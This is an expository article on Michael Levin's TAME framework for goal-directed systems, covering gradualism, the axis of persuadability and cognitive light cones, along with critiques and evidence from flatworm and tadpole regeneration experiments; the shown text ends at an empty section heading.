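# Michael Levin's TAME framework: Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere

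## What is TAME, and why does it reject a line between minds and mechanisms?

Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME) is a framework for recognising, comparing and influencing systems that pursue goals, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist who also trained in computer science, published it in *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* in March 2022. He directs the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University, where his group studies how cells build and repair bodies. TAME grew out of his earlier paper *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), in which he sought a definition of individuals that would cover evolved, artificial and extraterrestrial agents.

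*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) is a Perspective, a type of journal article that presents an argument rather than new data. Levin reviews experiments from his own and other laboratories and proposes a way to interpret them. He separates his hypotheses about how cells coordinate to build a body from the philosophical claim that minds are widespread. Biologists can test the hypotheses, he writes, without accepting the "minds everywhere" part. But this also means that a successful experiment on tissue does not by itself confirm the philosophical claim.

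Bioengineering prompted the proposal. Researchers have connected animal brains to robots, grown plates of neurons that learn to fly a simulated aircraft, and raised tadpoles that learn visual tasks with eyes on their tails. The usual signs of a mind don't help much with such creatures. Zoologists who want to know whether an octopus can plan will look at its brain, its relatives and the pressures under which it evolved, but a living construct that an engineer assembles from loose cells has no brain, no relatives of the same shape and no history of selection for what it does. Levin wants a method that would work on such a construct, and also on software, robots and life from other planets.

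### The vocabulary

Much of TAME's vocabulary comes from control theory, the engineering of self-regulating systems, and a household thermostat illustrates most of it. In *Mind Everywhere* (2026), a two-part article restating TAME, Levin and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health define an *agent* as a system able to promote its goals, and add that it need not be conscious or alive. A *goal* is a state that the system works to reach or keep, and the word implies no conscious purpose. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stores that number as its *setpoint*. When its sensor reads 17, the controller compares the two numbers and runs the heating until the difference disappears. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on again.

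Levin proposes the simple regulating circuit, such as the one in a thermostat, as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. He answers the common objection that a thermostat has no real goals by arguing that real goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive versions.

Levin uses *cognition* to mean the processing between perception and action that lets a system use the past and anticipate the future. A plain thermostat has next to none, because it responds only to the current reading. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up and starts the boiler an hour earlier has a little more.

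A *Self* is a more demanding notion. It has goals and memories, and others can reward or punish it, all at a larger scale than any of its parts could manage. Levin's example is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in the paw touch the lever and cells in the gut absorb the food, but no single cell does both, so the learned connection belongs to the whole rat. A thermostat is an agent but barely, if at all, a Self. As a whole, it keeps a temperature that neither its sensor nor its switch could keep alone, but it forms no such memories and nobody can reward it.

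Selves can contain other selves, since the cells of a body have goals of their own. They can also persist through change, as when a moth retains some of what it learned as a caterpillar even though its brain has been rebuilt. Levin compares selves by how far their largest achievable goals extend in space and time, which he calls the cognitive light cone. He treats *intelligence* as skill in navigating a problem space, a set of possible states. These states may be positions in the physical space animals move through, body shapes, or patterns of gene activity. Any estimate of intelligence therefore depends partly on the observer, who will underrate a system when its problem space is hard to see.

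### Three commitments

TAME starts from gradualism, the view that cognitive capacities come in degrees and kinds, with no sharp line where true cognition begins. Levin uses "degree" as shorthand for the shape and size of many separate capacities, not a rank on a single ladder with humans at the top. He accepts that the differences between minds can be very large, but he rejects the idea that some systems know things while others only "know" them in quotation marks. In his view, the quotation marks should go, because the only difference is how useful a model of a system becomes when it includes terms like "know."

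Levin also holds that minds don't depend on any particular material, a view called substrate independence. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) use computation as their model for this. Machines and organisms compute by different mechanisms, at different speeds, and use different amounts of energy, yet in many cases their outputs are indistinguishable. Rouleau and Levin think learning is similar, and object to scientists calling a change of response "learning" in an animal but mere "adaptation" in a slime mould when the measurements look the same.

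Levin extends the point from material to origin. He argues that evolution is a short-sighted search that never aimed at minds, and that if it could produce them, deliberate engineering should be able to as well. This removes an in-principle objection to engineered minds, but it does not show that every capacity transfers from one material to another, and evidence about learning does not automatically apply to sentience, the capacity for subjective experience. Origin may also matter in other ways. According to *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018), a thermostat's setpoint is a goal that comes from its program or design, whereas an organism's goals express natural selection. For Levin, such a difference does not reliably indicate how much agency either system has.

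Finally, TAME holds that experiment, not definition, must settle how much agency a system has. Levin adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For Levin, the right way to treat a system is whichever way gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. He arranges the options along an axis of persuadability, from physical rewiring to rational argument. This demand for experiment is in slight tension with gradualism, because if only tests can reveal how much cognition a system has, no general argument can establish beforehand that every system has some.

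### The case for gradualism

Levin's argument starts from ancestry. Humans have the capacities that people regard as marks of true cognition, such as having preferences or making plans, but on the usual view their remote single-celled ancestors did not. An unbroken chain of parents and offspring connects the two, and each generation differs only slightly from the last. If a sharp line exists, then at some point parents without true cognition produced a child with it. Levin finds no plausible reason to believe this happened.

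The same argument applies to embryonic development, on a shorter timescale. Every human adult was once a single cell, and the change from cell to embryo to child is also gradual. Someone who says that the adult has true preferences and the fertilised egg has none must either identify the moment preferences appeared or accept that they developed gradually. Levin compares the belief in such a moment to the legal rule that people become adults at 18, which courts need even though nobody thinks a mind changes on that birthday.

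Levin uses hybrids to argue that there is also no sharp line between living things and machines, even though they share no ancestry. One example is a person whose brain drives an assistive device through electrodes and a machine-learning chip, which he describes as 95% human and 5% robot. Another is a robot with cultured human brain cells on board, which is 5% human and 95% robot. He says engineers can build any mixture in between. No number of living cells seems to stand out as the point where the cells' "true" cognition spreads to the whole robot, and Levin concludes that there is no such line. He adds that even among natural organisms, biologists cannot agree whether real caring begins with fish, single cells, or perhaps mitochondria, which produce energy inside cells and descend from organisms that once lived independently.

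### What a smooth series can prove

These arguments don't rule out a difference in kind between minds and mechanisms. The ends of a gradual series can differ in kind even when nobody can say where the change happens, as day differs from night despite dusk. The arguments resemble the ancient paradox of the heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, a single grain should still count as a heap, but nobody accepts that conclusion. At most, the chain of ancestors shows that the boundary of cognition is vague.

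The lack of a first case does not by itself show that every case has a little of the trait. A row of paint samples can run from red to yellow without a visible break, yet the yellow at the end is not slightly red. Similarly, the distant ancestors of animals with memory may have had no faint memory, only the parts from which memory later developed.

Gradual change in a body can also abruptly change what the body does, as when water cools degree by degree and then freezes at one temperature. For a closer example, suppose the wire from a thermostat's sensor stops a millimetre short of the controller, and someone moves it forward by a hundredth of a millimetre at a time. Regulation begins only when the wire makes contact. Levin could reply that contact itself has degrees, since a loose or dirty joint works intermittently. But nearly all the positions still lie on one side of the change, and contact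 closes the feedback loop that gives the thermostat its goal.

The hybrid series is weak for a different reason. It varies the proportion of living material, which on Levin's own view doesn't determine whether a system has a mind. The argument works well against people who think a mind depends on living tissue as such, because they must say how much tissue is enough. It is much weaker against people who think having goals depends on how a system is organised.

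Bourrat and Barron (2026) offer a criterion of that kind in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They count an entity as a candidate for having goals if it could maintain itself and reproduce after being isolated and moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Most organisms pass this test, as do whole honeybee colonies and many cells. Genes and most tissues and organs fail because they survive only when correctly connected to a larger system. Bourrat and Barron confine the test to biology, but a thermostat would presumably fail it too, since it neither repairs nor copies itself.

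Bourrat and Barron admit that the test is crude and that its result depends on the environment one chooses. A chromosome, for example, can qualify within the cell nucleus but not in the cell as a whole. Still, the test identifies a difference in organisation that can't be dismissed by counting living cells. They also complain that Levin leaves unclear whether cells have goals or only act as if they did. This disagreement is fundamental, because refusing to separate the two is part of Levin's gradualism.

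In a passage on consciousness, Levin calls continuity the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until evidence overturns it, though he does not claim to have proved it. He gives the same reasons there as in his case about cognition. He argues that minds depend on bodies and bodies change gradually, so anyone who believes in a jump should specify the indivisible bodily change that causes it. He allows that someone may yet discover one.

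Treating continuity as the null hypothesis is a reasonable research policy because it encourages people to look for intermediate forms and discourages them from believing in jumps that nobody can locate. But the hypothesis gains no support from cases where nobody has tested it, and the demand that opponents identify an indivisible change is too strict. Water freezes through a collective change in its molecules, not because of any single one. It would be fairer to ask opponents to identify a change in organisation and an ability that appears with it.

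### Does the continuum have a zero?

If cognition comes in degrees, the scale may or may not have a true zero. Levin left this question open in 2022 and looked to physics for the bottom of the scale. Physicists can derive a particle's path from the principle of least action, where the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the travel time. Between two fixed points, the particle follows a path for which small variations leave the action unchanged to first order. Described this way, the path seems to depend on where the particle will end up, and Levin counts this, together with quantum indeterminacy, as a minimal degree of goal-directedness. He then suggests that consciousness may have no true zero either.

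The physics provides only weak support for this claim. Newton's laws give the same path from the forces acting at each moment, without reference to the endpoint. A free particle knocked off course also does not return to its original path.

In the same paper, Levin writes that nobody should credit a thermos with knowing whether to keep its contents hot or cold. No model of thermos cognition explains its behaviour better than basic thermodynamics, or helps anyone build a better thermos. This is consistent with what he says about particles, because the thermos is a whole and the particles are its parts. Levin similarly says that biological organisation amplifies whatever particles have, but piling them together in a rock does not.

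Levin and Resnik argue that a system needs at least persistence and plasticity to have any intelligence. Persistence means that it keeps working toward a goal despite difficulties. Plasticity means that it can reach the goal from different starting points and that the goal can change. A thermostat qualifies because it keeps heating with the window open, can start from any temperature and can be set to a new one. A chunk of granite and a diamond do not qualify. Levin and Resnik say they are not defending panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout the physical world.

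These two conditions are not enough without the rest of the framework, because a marble in a bowl meets both. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, and reshaping the bowl can move its resting place. But the marble has no stored target and no way to measure its distance from one. It also fails the test that Levin applies to the thermos, because describing the marble as having goals adds nothing to a mechanical explanation of its motion.

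The 2022 and 2026 statements about intelligence are fairly consistent. Together they imply that granite and thermoses have none, thermostats have a little, and particles have at most a precursor. This sets a lower boundary, though perhaps a blurred one, which is compatible with gradualism. Dodig-Crnkovic (2026), in *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, accepts a spectrum of cognition but restricts it to living systems. She attributes only "proto-cognition" to materials that store information and adapt, since they do not maintain themselves and nothing is good or bad for them. Levin's boundary is lower than hers and less settled. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, suggest that the continuum might begin with molecular networks or materials.

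Levin's statements about consciousness are inconsistent. In 2022 he contrasted TAME with "other panpsychist views", as if it were one of them, and doubted that the scale has a zero. Levin and Resnik set aside the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience at all, but they say that subjective experience emerges at some point on the spectrum of intelligence, which implies that there is none below that point. Levin called his earlier remarks provisional, but he does not seem to have dropped them. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that he verified in July 2026, reports his view that cognition extends at least as far down as chemical networks and that consciousness likely does too.

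Levin goes further in a later post, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, where he writes that consciousness "goes all the way down" and that minds are non-physical patterns that enter the world through bodies. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* classes this idea as a kind of dualist and panpsychist proposal. The 2026 disclaimer therefore does not cover everything Levin believes, although TAME's experimental method does not require this view of minds.

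The kind of experiments TAME recommends cannot currently show whether a system is sentient. Rouleau and Levin point out that nobody can measure sentience directly, even in another human, and they leave open how small a sentient system could be. Testing a thermostat's behaviour can show whether it regulates temperature, but not whether it feels anything. Levin doubts that an outside observer can say anything definitive about consciousness, and he defends his speculation only by saying that he sees no rigorous way to show that a rival view is better.

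## How does the axis of persuadability place a system?

Levin would have researchers test how much agency a system has by trying different methods of changing its behaviour, which he arranges along an axis of persuadability. He marks four points on this axis with a clock, a thermostat, an animal and a human. From the clock to the human, the controller (whoever is trying to change the behaviour) needs to know less about the system's inner workings, because the system does more to bring about the change itself.

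A mechanical clock is at the left end of the axis. Rewards and arguments have no effect on it. A pendulum clock doesn't adjust itself, so to make it run slower, a clockmaker has to know that the pendulum sets the pace and then lengthen the pendulum.

The owner of a thermostat needs to know less. She has to know how to read and change the setpoint, but not how the boiler works or when to fire it, because the thermostat controls the boiler.

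An animal trainer doesn't need to know where the animal stores its goals. The trainer provides rewards and punishments, and the animal changes its own behaviour. Levin's example is a pigeon that learned to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts. To get this result from the bottom up, researchers would have to read the image from individual neurons, classify it, and drive other neurons so that the bird walked to a button and pressed it. Levin doubts that anyone will manage this in our lifetimes. But people can train the pigeon, as they trained animals for millennia without knowing how brains work.

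With a human, the controller can give reasons. A doctor who explains in three sentences why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics may change the patient's behaviour for two weeks, and the patient works out the rest, such as packing the pills for a trip. The doctor has to know the patient's language and what the patient would accept as a reason. Levin notes that openness to reasons also makes people vulnerable, since a sceptical or existential argument can leave a person depressed. He uses "persuasion" only for systems that understand an argument, not for those that a signal merely triggers.

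The four points are only examples. A researcher can place a system too high or too low on the axis. Crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams gives the researcher no control over it, and steering a pigeon neuron by neuron is impossible.

### Comparing effort and results

Levin judges a system's position on the axis by the ratio of the prediction and control a method gives to the effort and knowledge the controller puts in. His 2022 paper gives no formula or units for this ratio. Neither do Levin and Resnik, although they call the ratio a reliable sign that an engineer has found the best level at which to deal with a complex system. They also value a framework for the discoveries it leads to, but say this benefit becomes visible only over decades.

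Suppose a homeowner wants to keep a house at 22°C for a day. She can check a thermometer every half hour and decide each time whether to switch the heater on or off, which takes 48 decisions. Or she can set the thermostat to 22 once. If both methods keep the house equally close to 22, the setpoint gives her the same control with one decision instead of 48. Explaining to the thermostat why she feels cold would take effort and change nothing. On this evidence, the thermostat belongs at the second of Levin's four points.

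Now suppose the control panel is unfamiliar, and learning to use it takes as much effort as 60 manual decisions, or 400 for a less skilled owner. The table gives the total effort in each case, measured in manual decisions.

| Period | Manual switching | Setpoint, panel familiar | Setpoint, 60 to learn | Setpoint, 400 to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2 | 1 | 61 | 401 |
| One day | 48 | 1 | 61 | 401 |
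| One week | 336 | 1 | 61 | 401 |
| 30 days | 1,440 | 1 | 61 | 401 |

An owner who has to learn the thermostat's panel spends less effort switching the heater by hand if she only needs it for one day. Over a week, using the setpoint takes her less effort, but the less skilled owner doesn't benefit until the ninth day. The thermostat is the same in every case. The totals would change again if they included the work of designing and installing it. The pigeon raises a similar choice about what work to count, since evolution has already produced its brain and the trainer doesn't have to.

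Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't control it, so a single ratio also needs a rule for weighing prediction against control. The task matters too. The easiest way to keep a man in a room may be to lock the door, but that would work equally well on an animal and doesn't show that the man can't be persuaded by argument.

Efficiency alone also cannot distinguish persuasion from triggering. Talking is the easiest way to operate a voice-controlled heater, but Levin would not place the heater beside humans for that reason. An experimenter would have to keep the command the same, vary the reasons given for it, and see whether the quality of the argument made any difference. This would test how the system handles the words, which the efficiency ratio does not measure.

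The axis can still be useful, but a system's position on it means little until the experimenter states the task, the time period and the controller's training. Levin and Resnik accept part of this when they say that control depends on the observer's skill in choosing the right tools.

### How far goals reach

Levin compares agents using the cognitive light cone. The idea of comparing selves by the scale of their goals goes back to *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*. In physics, a light cone contains the events that a signal can reach without travelling faster than light. Levin adapts this diagram to show the goals an agent can have. He plots space on one axis and time on the other, and draws a boundary around the states that the agent can represent or work to change.

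A bacterium has very little memory and follows chemical gradients in its immediate surroundings, so its cognitive light cone is tiny. A rat remembers more and plans a little, but it can't effectively care about what will happen in the next town two months from now. Humans can devote their lives to the future of the planet, even beyond their own deaths.

The cone measures how far an agent's goals reach, not how far it can sense. A moth can see the moon but has no goals for it. Levin suggests looking at what can stress an agent, meaning what can pressure it to take corrective action. A low local sugar level might stress a cell, and a rival's approach might stress an animal, but only some agents can worry about global inequality. The boundary can also move within one life. Levin describes a person who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys, because by midnight they will care more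 about a snack than about long-term health.

Levin gives no procedure for measuring the size of a goal, and size alone can mislead. The heating controller of a large office building may regulate 50 floors on a year-long schedule. Read literally, its target extends further in time than anything a rat plans. Levin could reply that the engineers who wrote the schedule hold the long-term goal, or that the controller only compares one reading with one number. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on how the system produces its behaviour as well as on how far the goal extends. Levin does allow for extra dimensions, such as kinds of learning.

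### Skill in a problem space

An agent with modest goals may be very good at reaching them. To describe this skill, *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) makes the idea of a problem space more precise by adding a measure of the distance between states. For two DNA sequences, the distance might be the number of letters that differ. A cell's pattern of gene activity is a point in a space of possible patterns, and a change in that pattern is a path. Fields and Levin adopt the psychologist William James's view of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means and apply it to any such space.

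Levin illustrates skill with a dog that wants something on the other side of a fence. Suppose that the dog and its food are each one metre from the fence, directly opposite each other, and the gate is ten metres along. The dog starts two metres from the food, but has to let the distance grow to about ten metres before it can get through. An animal that only ever reduced the distance would stay at the fence. Mathematicians call that spot a local optimum, because every small step away makes things worse even though a better place exists elsewhere. An experimenter can measure how far an agent will move away from its goal in order to reach it. A dog wandering at random might find the gate once, so the experimenter would need to move the gate and see whether the dog still did better than chance.

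Fields and Levin suggested that the ability to escape local optima could become a formal IQ for a given space. Chis-Ciure and Levin later proposed a related measure that compares an agent with a random search:

K = log₁₀(cost of random search ÷ cost of the agent's search)

A K of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it is ten times more efficient. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba drifting at random would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover ten cell lengths, whereas one following a chemical signal takes about 100. The second amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster, which gives it a K of about 2.2 to 2.3.

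They also calculate K for flatworms that lose their heads in a barium solution and regrow heads that tolerate it. They assume that tolerating barium requires changing a particular set of ten genes out of 2,700, so there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. Even with 100,000 stem cells each testing one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms need 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

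The flatworm figure depends heavily on the imagined random search. If a million combinations worked instead of one, K would drop from 21 to about 15. If partial solutions helped a little, cells could improve step by step, and a random search through complete combinations would be the wrong comparison. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as its baseline and say that using it forces researchers to state their assumptions. Beating chance is also weak evidence of intelligence. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom much sooner than a marble moving at random would. K can compare the skill of systems that researchers already have reason to call agents, but a high score does not make something an agent. K also measures the effort the system saves, whereas the ratio behind the axis concerns the controller's effort.

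Fields and Levin use active inference, a theory in which systems act to keep their predictions accurate, to explain where problem spaces come from. They treat a system's boundary as a set of variables through which all information enters or leaves. If a boundary has *n* variables, each with *m* distinguishable values, they describe its state in a space of *N* = *nm* dimensions. A thousand variables with ten values each would give 10,000 dimensions, far too many for an organism to model in full. Organisms therefore model groups of variables that change together. When an animal walks, the positions of the objects around it shift together, and a model of this pattern is a model of ordinary three-dimensional space. Chemical concentrations also vary together and form the space in which a bacterium searches for food.

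Fields and Levin say the same mathematics applies to any physical system that lasts long enough for someone to identify it, and they cite a model of the global climate. Fitting it to a cell therefore does not show that the cell is more of an agent than the climate is. They look for the difference in layers of organisation. In an organism, larger units shape the options of their parts so that the parts serve the larger unit's goals, whereas water running downhill is not organised this way.

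Two papers from January 2026 extend this approach. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) pairs navigation with remapping, which means updating the internal map of a space after experience, as the dog would have to do if someone locked the gate. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), including Levin, compare systems along several dimensions instead of one. They find clusters of known systems with large empty regions between them, which they attribute to evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of design. A scale of cognition can therefore be continuous without having a real system at every point.

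### From Dennett's stance to Levin's axis

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer can use the physical stance, which starts from the physical facts, or the design stance, which starts from what the system is for. An observer using the intentional stance works out what a rational agent in the system's situation ought to believe and want, and predicts that the system will act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to trace the currents in its chips.

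Levin keeps Dennett's idea that success justifies a description of a system, but he adds control to prediction and allows for many more methods. For example, a trainer can change what a pigeon does without any theory of what the pigeon believes, so training does not fit neatly under any of Dennett's stances. These additions make the axis more practical. But evidence that training works is not in itself evidence that the animal has beliefs, so a researcher would need a separate test to claim that it does.

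Levin and his co-authors describe the status of these claims in different ways. Chis-Ciure and Levin treat a statement about cognition as a claim that certain methods of interaction work. Like Dennett, they consider such claims relative to the observer, and they deny that there is a unique ground truth. Levin and Resnik write that a goal *exists* whenever the tools of control theory or behavioural science make it possible to predict and control a system well. Bourrat and Barron object to this kind of shift from saying that talk of goals is useful to saying that goals exist. They read Dennett as accepting such talk for its benefits, without a commitment to intrinsic purposes. They find that his 2020 essay with Levin sometimes suggests something stronger.

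### Can a useful description be false?

In the early 1900s, people in Berlin posed sums to a horse called Clever Hans, who tapped out the answers with a hoof. Anyone who assumed that Hans could do arithmetic would usually have predicted the number of taps correctly, so the assumption was useful even though it was false. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been responding to small, unintended movements by the people around him.

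Bourrat and Barron give examples from biology. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood replaces a long description of fluids and muscle, yet they consider the heart a poor candidate for having its own goals. Biologists also once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers control her. Such shorthand may fail outside its usual conditions, and people may start to take an "as if" literally. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha similarly distinguishes organisms that are agents from organisms that only act as if they were. He suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity.

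Levin has a good answer to the case of Hans. Pfungst exposed the mistake by an intervention, which effectively moved the horse's counting from the fourth point on the axis to the third, where signals and rewards shape behavior. Levin and Resnik demand this kind of experiment and reject complexity or a lifelike appearance as evidence of intelligence. A description that keeps working under new interventions has a better claim to be true than one that only fits familiar cases, but its success doesn't prove it true. Sailors have long navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists.

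The observer's role raises a different difficulty, because Levin and Resnik call the detection of agency both fallible and "observer-dependent (not objective)". An observer can be wrong about a system only if there is some fact to be wrong about. Fields and Levin argue that an experimenter can never determine from outside which space a system itself is using, and compare this to working out a program's design from its inputs and outputs. They conclude that several observers' accounts of a system could be equally useful.

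The thermostat example suggests a way to reconcile these statements. A particular owner, over a particular week, gets more from the setpoint than from the switch. This is a fact about the owner and the thermostat together, much as whether a key fits depends on both the key and the lock. It depends on the observer but isn't a matter of opinion. However, it doesn't give a single number for how much mind the thermostat has.

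Levin and Resnik also list 26 characteristics associated with intelligence, including learning, delayed gratification and language. These are properties of the system, and an experimenter can test for many of them without asking which form of control takes the least effort. A profile of these characteristics would address the worry about observers better than a position on the axis does. According to Quanta Magazine, biologists still lack a proper theory of agency, and the researcher Henry Potter recommends developing indicators for its separate dimensions.

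### Anthropomorphism and materialism

Many scientists guard against over-attribution with Morgan's Canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental capacity when a lower one is enough. Levin thinks the rule makes scientists overlook real capacities, which harms medicine, engineering and ethics. He and Resnik want researchers to start with no bias in either direction and settle the question by experiment. That is sensible when over-attribution and under-attribution are equally likely. But Levin says that humans readily attribute agency, as Hans's audience did. A cautious starting point helps to correct for that habit, and it does no harm if researchers still run the experiments that could overturn it.

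Critics also ask why anyone should call a tissue intelligent if it only follows the rules of chemistry. Levin and Resnik reply that human brains follow the rules of chemistry too, so humans have no special property beyond physics that one could wrongly project onto cells. This reply defeats the argument that chemistry excludes intelligence, but it does not show that any particular system is intelligent, since a thermos also follows the laws of physics.

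James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, makes a more careful objection in the Quanta essay. He says that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and deliberation, and that it is unclear what remains when those are absent. Levin and Resnik can meet this objection only by tying each term to a specific test and claiming no more than the test shows. Their definitions of agent and goal partly do this. Levin's earlier statement that there is "no such thing as 'anthropomorphizing'" does not help. He made an exception for crediting simple systems with human-level cognition, which he called rare and trivial. But that is what most people mean by anthropomorphizing, and Levin himself warns against it when he cautions against attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats.

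The reply on materialism is stronger. Levin and Resnik deny that they assume irreducible minds, and they expect to find a physical mechanism behind every goal-directed act. They compare goals to computer algorithms, which obey the laws of electromagnetism, even though a programmer who had only those laws to work with would get very little done. Bourrat and Barron likewise accept explanations in terms of goals if a physical explanation is also possible in principle. The reply is harder to reconcile with Levin's later suggestion that minds are non-physical patterns.

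As a defence of TAME's method, the reply also answers part of the criticism by DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) in *Biological agency*. They attack the claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms, but Levin and Resnik do not claim that mechanisms cannot explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne also complain that talk of agency either renames familiar biology or explains nothing. That complaint still applies even if such talk is compatible with physics, because a redundant description can be compatible with physics too. To answer it, Levin and Resnik have to show that thinking in terms of goals leads researchers to interventions they would otherwise have missed.

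## Do experiments on cells and tissues support TAME?

Levin and Resnik draw most of their evidence from morphogenesis, the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body. A salamander that loses a leg regrows it wherever the leg was cut, and growth stops when the leg is complete. Some embryos develop into two normal twins when cut in half. In both cases cells reach the same anatomy from different starting points and then stop, much as a thermostat heats a room to a set temperature and then turns the heat off. The finished leg is far larger than any cell in it, so if the leg is a goal, the goal belongs to the group of cells rather than to any single cell.

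Cells can also build the same structure by different means. A newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around its central channel. In the 1940s the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts whose extra chromosomes made their cells unusually large. Fewer cells surrounded the channel in these animals, and when the cells were very large, a single cell wrapped around itself and still enclosed a proper channel. Levin points out that the cells had switched mechanisms, from coordinating with their neighbours to bending their own internal skeletons.

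Levin asks where tissue stores the correct shape, and whether someone could rewrite that shape without changing the genes. Rewriting matters most for TAME, because reaching the same shape from many starting points doesn't show that tissue has a setpoint, meaning a stored target that it works toward. A marble in a bowl also reaches the same place from many starting points. To show that tissue has a setpoint, an experimenter has to change the setpoint and then see the tissue build a different shape.

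### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the middle pieces for three days in octanol, a drug that blocks gap junctions (the channels that join the interiors of neighbouring cells). Then they moved the pieces to plain water. After three weeks, 25% of 593 pieces had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal and about 3% had no eyes.

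The researchers cut 100 two-headed worms again, in plain water, and all 100 regrew two heads. Octanol leaves the tissues within a day, and nobody had altered the worms' genes.

Durant and colleagues cut 155 of the normal-looking worms again in plain water, and 23% grew two heads. The drug had changed the normal-looking worms too, although most laboratories would have counted them as unaffected. Their activity of several head and tail genes was normal, and so was their distribution of dividing stem cells.

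The researchers found the difference with a voltage-sensitive dye. The inside of a cell is usually negative relative to the outside, and in an ordinary planarian, cells are less negative at the head end than at the tail. Altered worms that later grew two heads had a headlike voltage at both ends before anyone cut them. Levin calls this voltage pattern a memory of what to build after an injury because it does not match the body the worm has at the time.

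Durant and colleagues also reversed the change. They cut two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes cells more negative inside. Of 102 worms, 34% regrew a single head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 untreated worms stayed two-headed. Among 100 altered worms that looked normal, the same drug reduced the share that grew two heads to 1%.

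These experiments put planarian regeneration at about the thermostat's position on the axis of persuadability, because the experimenters changed what the tissue would build and left the building to the cells. But a reset thermostat keeps to its new setting, whereas an altered worm still grows a single head about three times in four, and two neighbouring pieces of the same worm can turn out differently.

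The drug had changed the odds of a worm growing one head or two. Two-headed worms never reverted on their own, so if the odds stayed at 75 to 25, about 32% of the worms (0.75⁴) would still have one head after the treatment and three further cuts. Repeating the dose did not make two heads more likely. When the researchers gave octanol to 439 altered worms, 24.5% grew two heads.

The voltage evidence also has limits. The dye reveals only about the outermost 50 micrometres of the body. The comparison also focused on worms that went on to grow two heads, so it does not show how often worms with the same voltage pattern grow only one.

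### Tadpoles that correct their faces

In 2012, Vandenberg, Levin and colleagues interfered with an ion pump in frog embryos and produced tadpoles with misplaced eyes, nostrils and jaws. According to Levin, most became largely normal frogs. The organs moved along unusual paths, sometimes went too far and came back, and stopped near the right places.

Kelly McLaughlin's laboratory, also at Tufts, followed this up by deforming the face in other ways. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019) used three drugs and an injected molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They compared 120 untreated tadpoles with groups of 60 to 76. In tadpoles given one of the drugs, thioridazine, the angle of the nostrils was more than 10 degrees off at first and less than 3 degrees off a few developmental stages later. Over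 the same period, the share of these tadpoles with severely malformed cartilage fell from over 60% to 13%.

The tadpoles' faces improved before metamorphosis, and the improvement did not appear to depend on thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis. This strengthens Levin's case, because the faces are less likely to have improved only as a by-product of turning into a frog.

This ability has limits. At every stage, between 90% and 98% of tadpoles treated with a different drug, ICI 118,551, had severely malformed or missing cartilage. Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles of this age can reshape cartilage but can't make a missing piece. Even some tadpoles treated with thioridazine corrected one eye but left the other misshapen.

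*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, describes defects that tadpoles do not correct even when the parts are present. The researchers exposed embryos to the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. The lower jaw cartilage became more deformed over time in every treated animal, and eyes that had looked normal at first became abnormal.

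A defender of the setpoint hypothesis could explain this in two ways. Ivermectin might have damaged the machinery of repair while leaving the target intact, or it might have changed the target. The second explanation is plausible because ivermectin opens chloride channels and, according to the review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, can produce two-headed planarians when there is enough chloride in the water. But if researchers can explain every corrected face by an intact target and every uncorrected face by an altered one, no result could count against the hypothesis. To test it, they would have to identify the target before they know the outcome, as Durant and colleagues tried to do with the dye.

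The tadpole studies therefore give TAME less support than the flatworm studies do. They show that a developing face can reduce its own errors, but nobody got a tadpole to build a new face that they had chosen.

### Heads that tolerate barium

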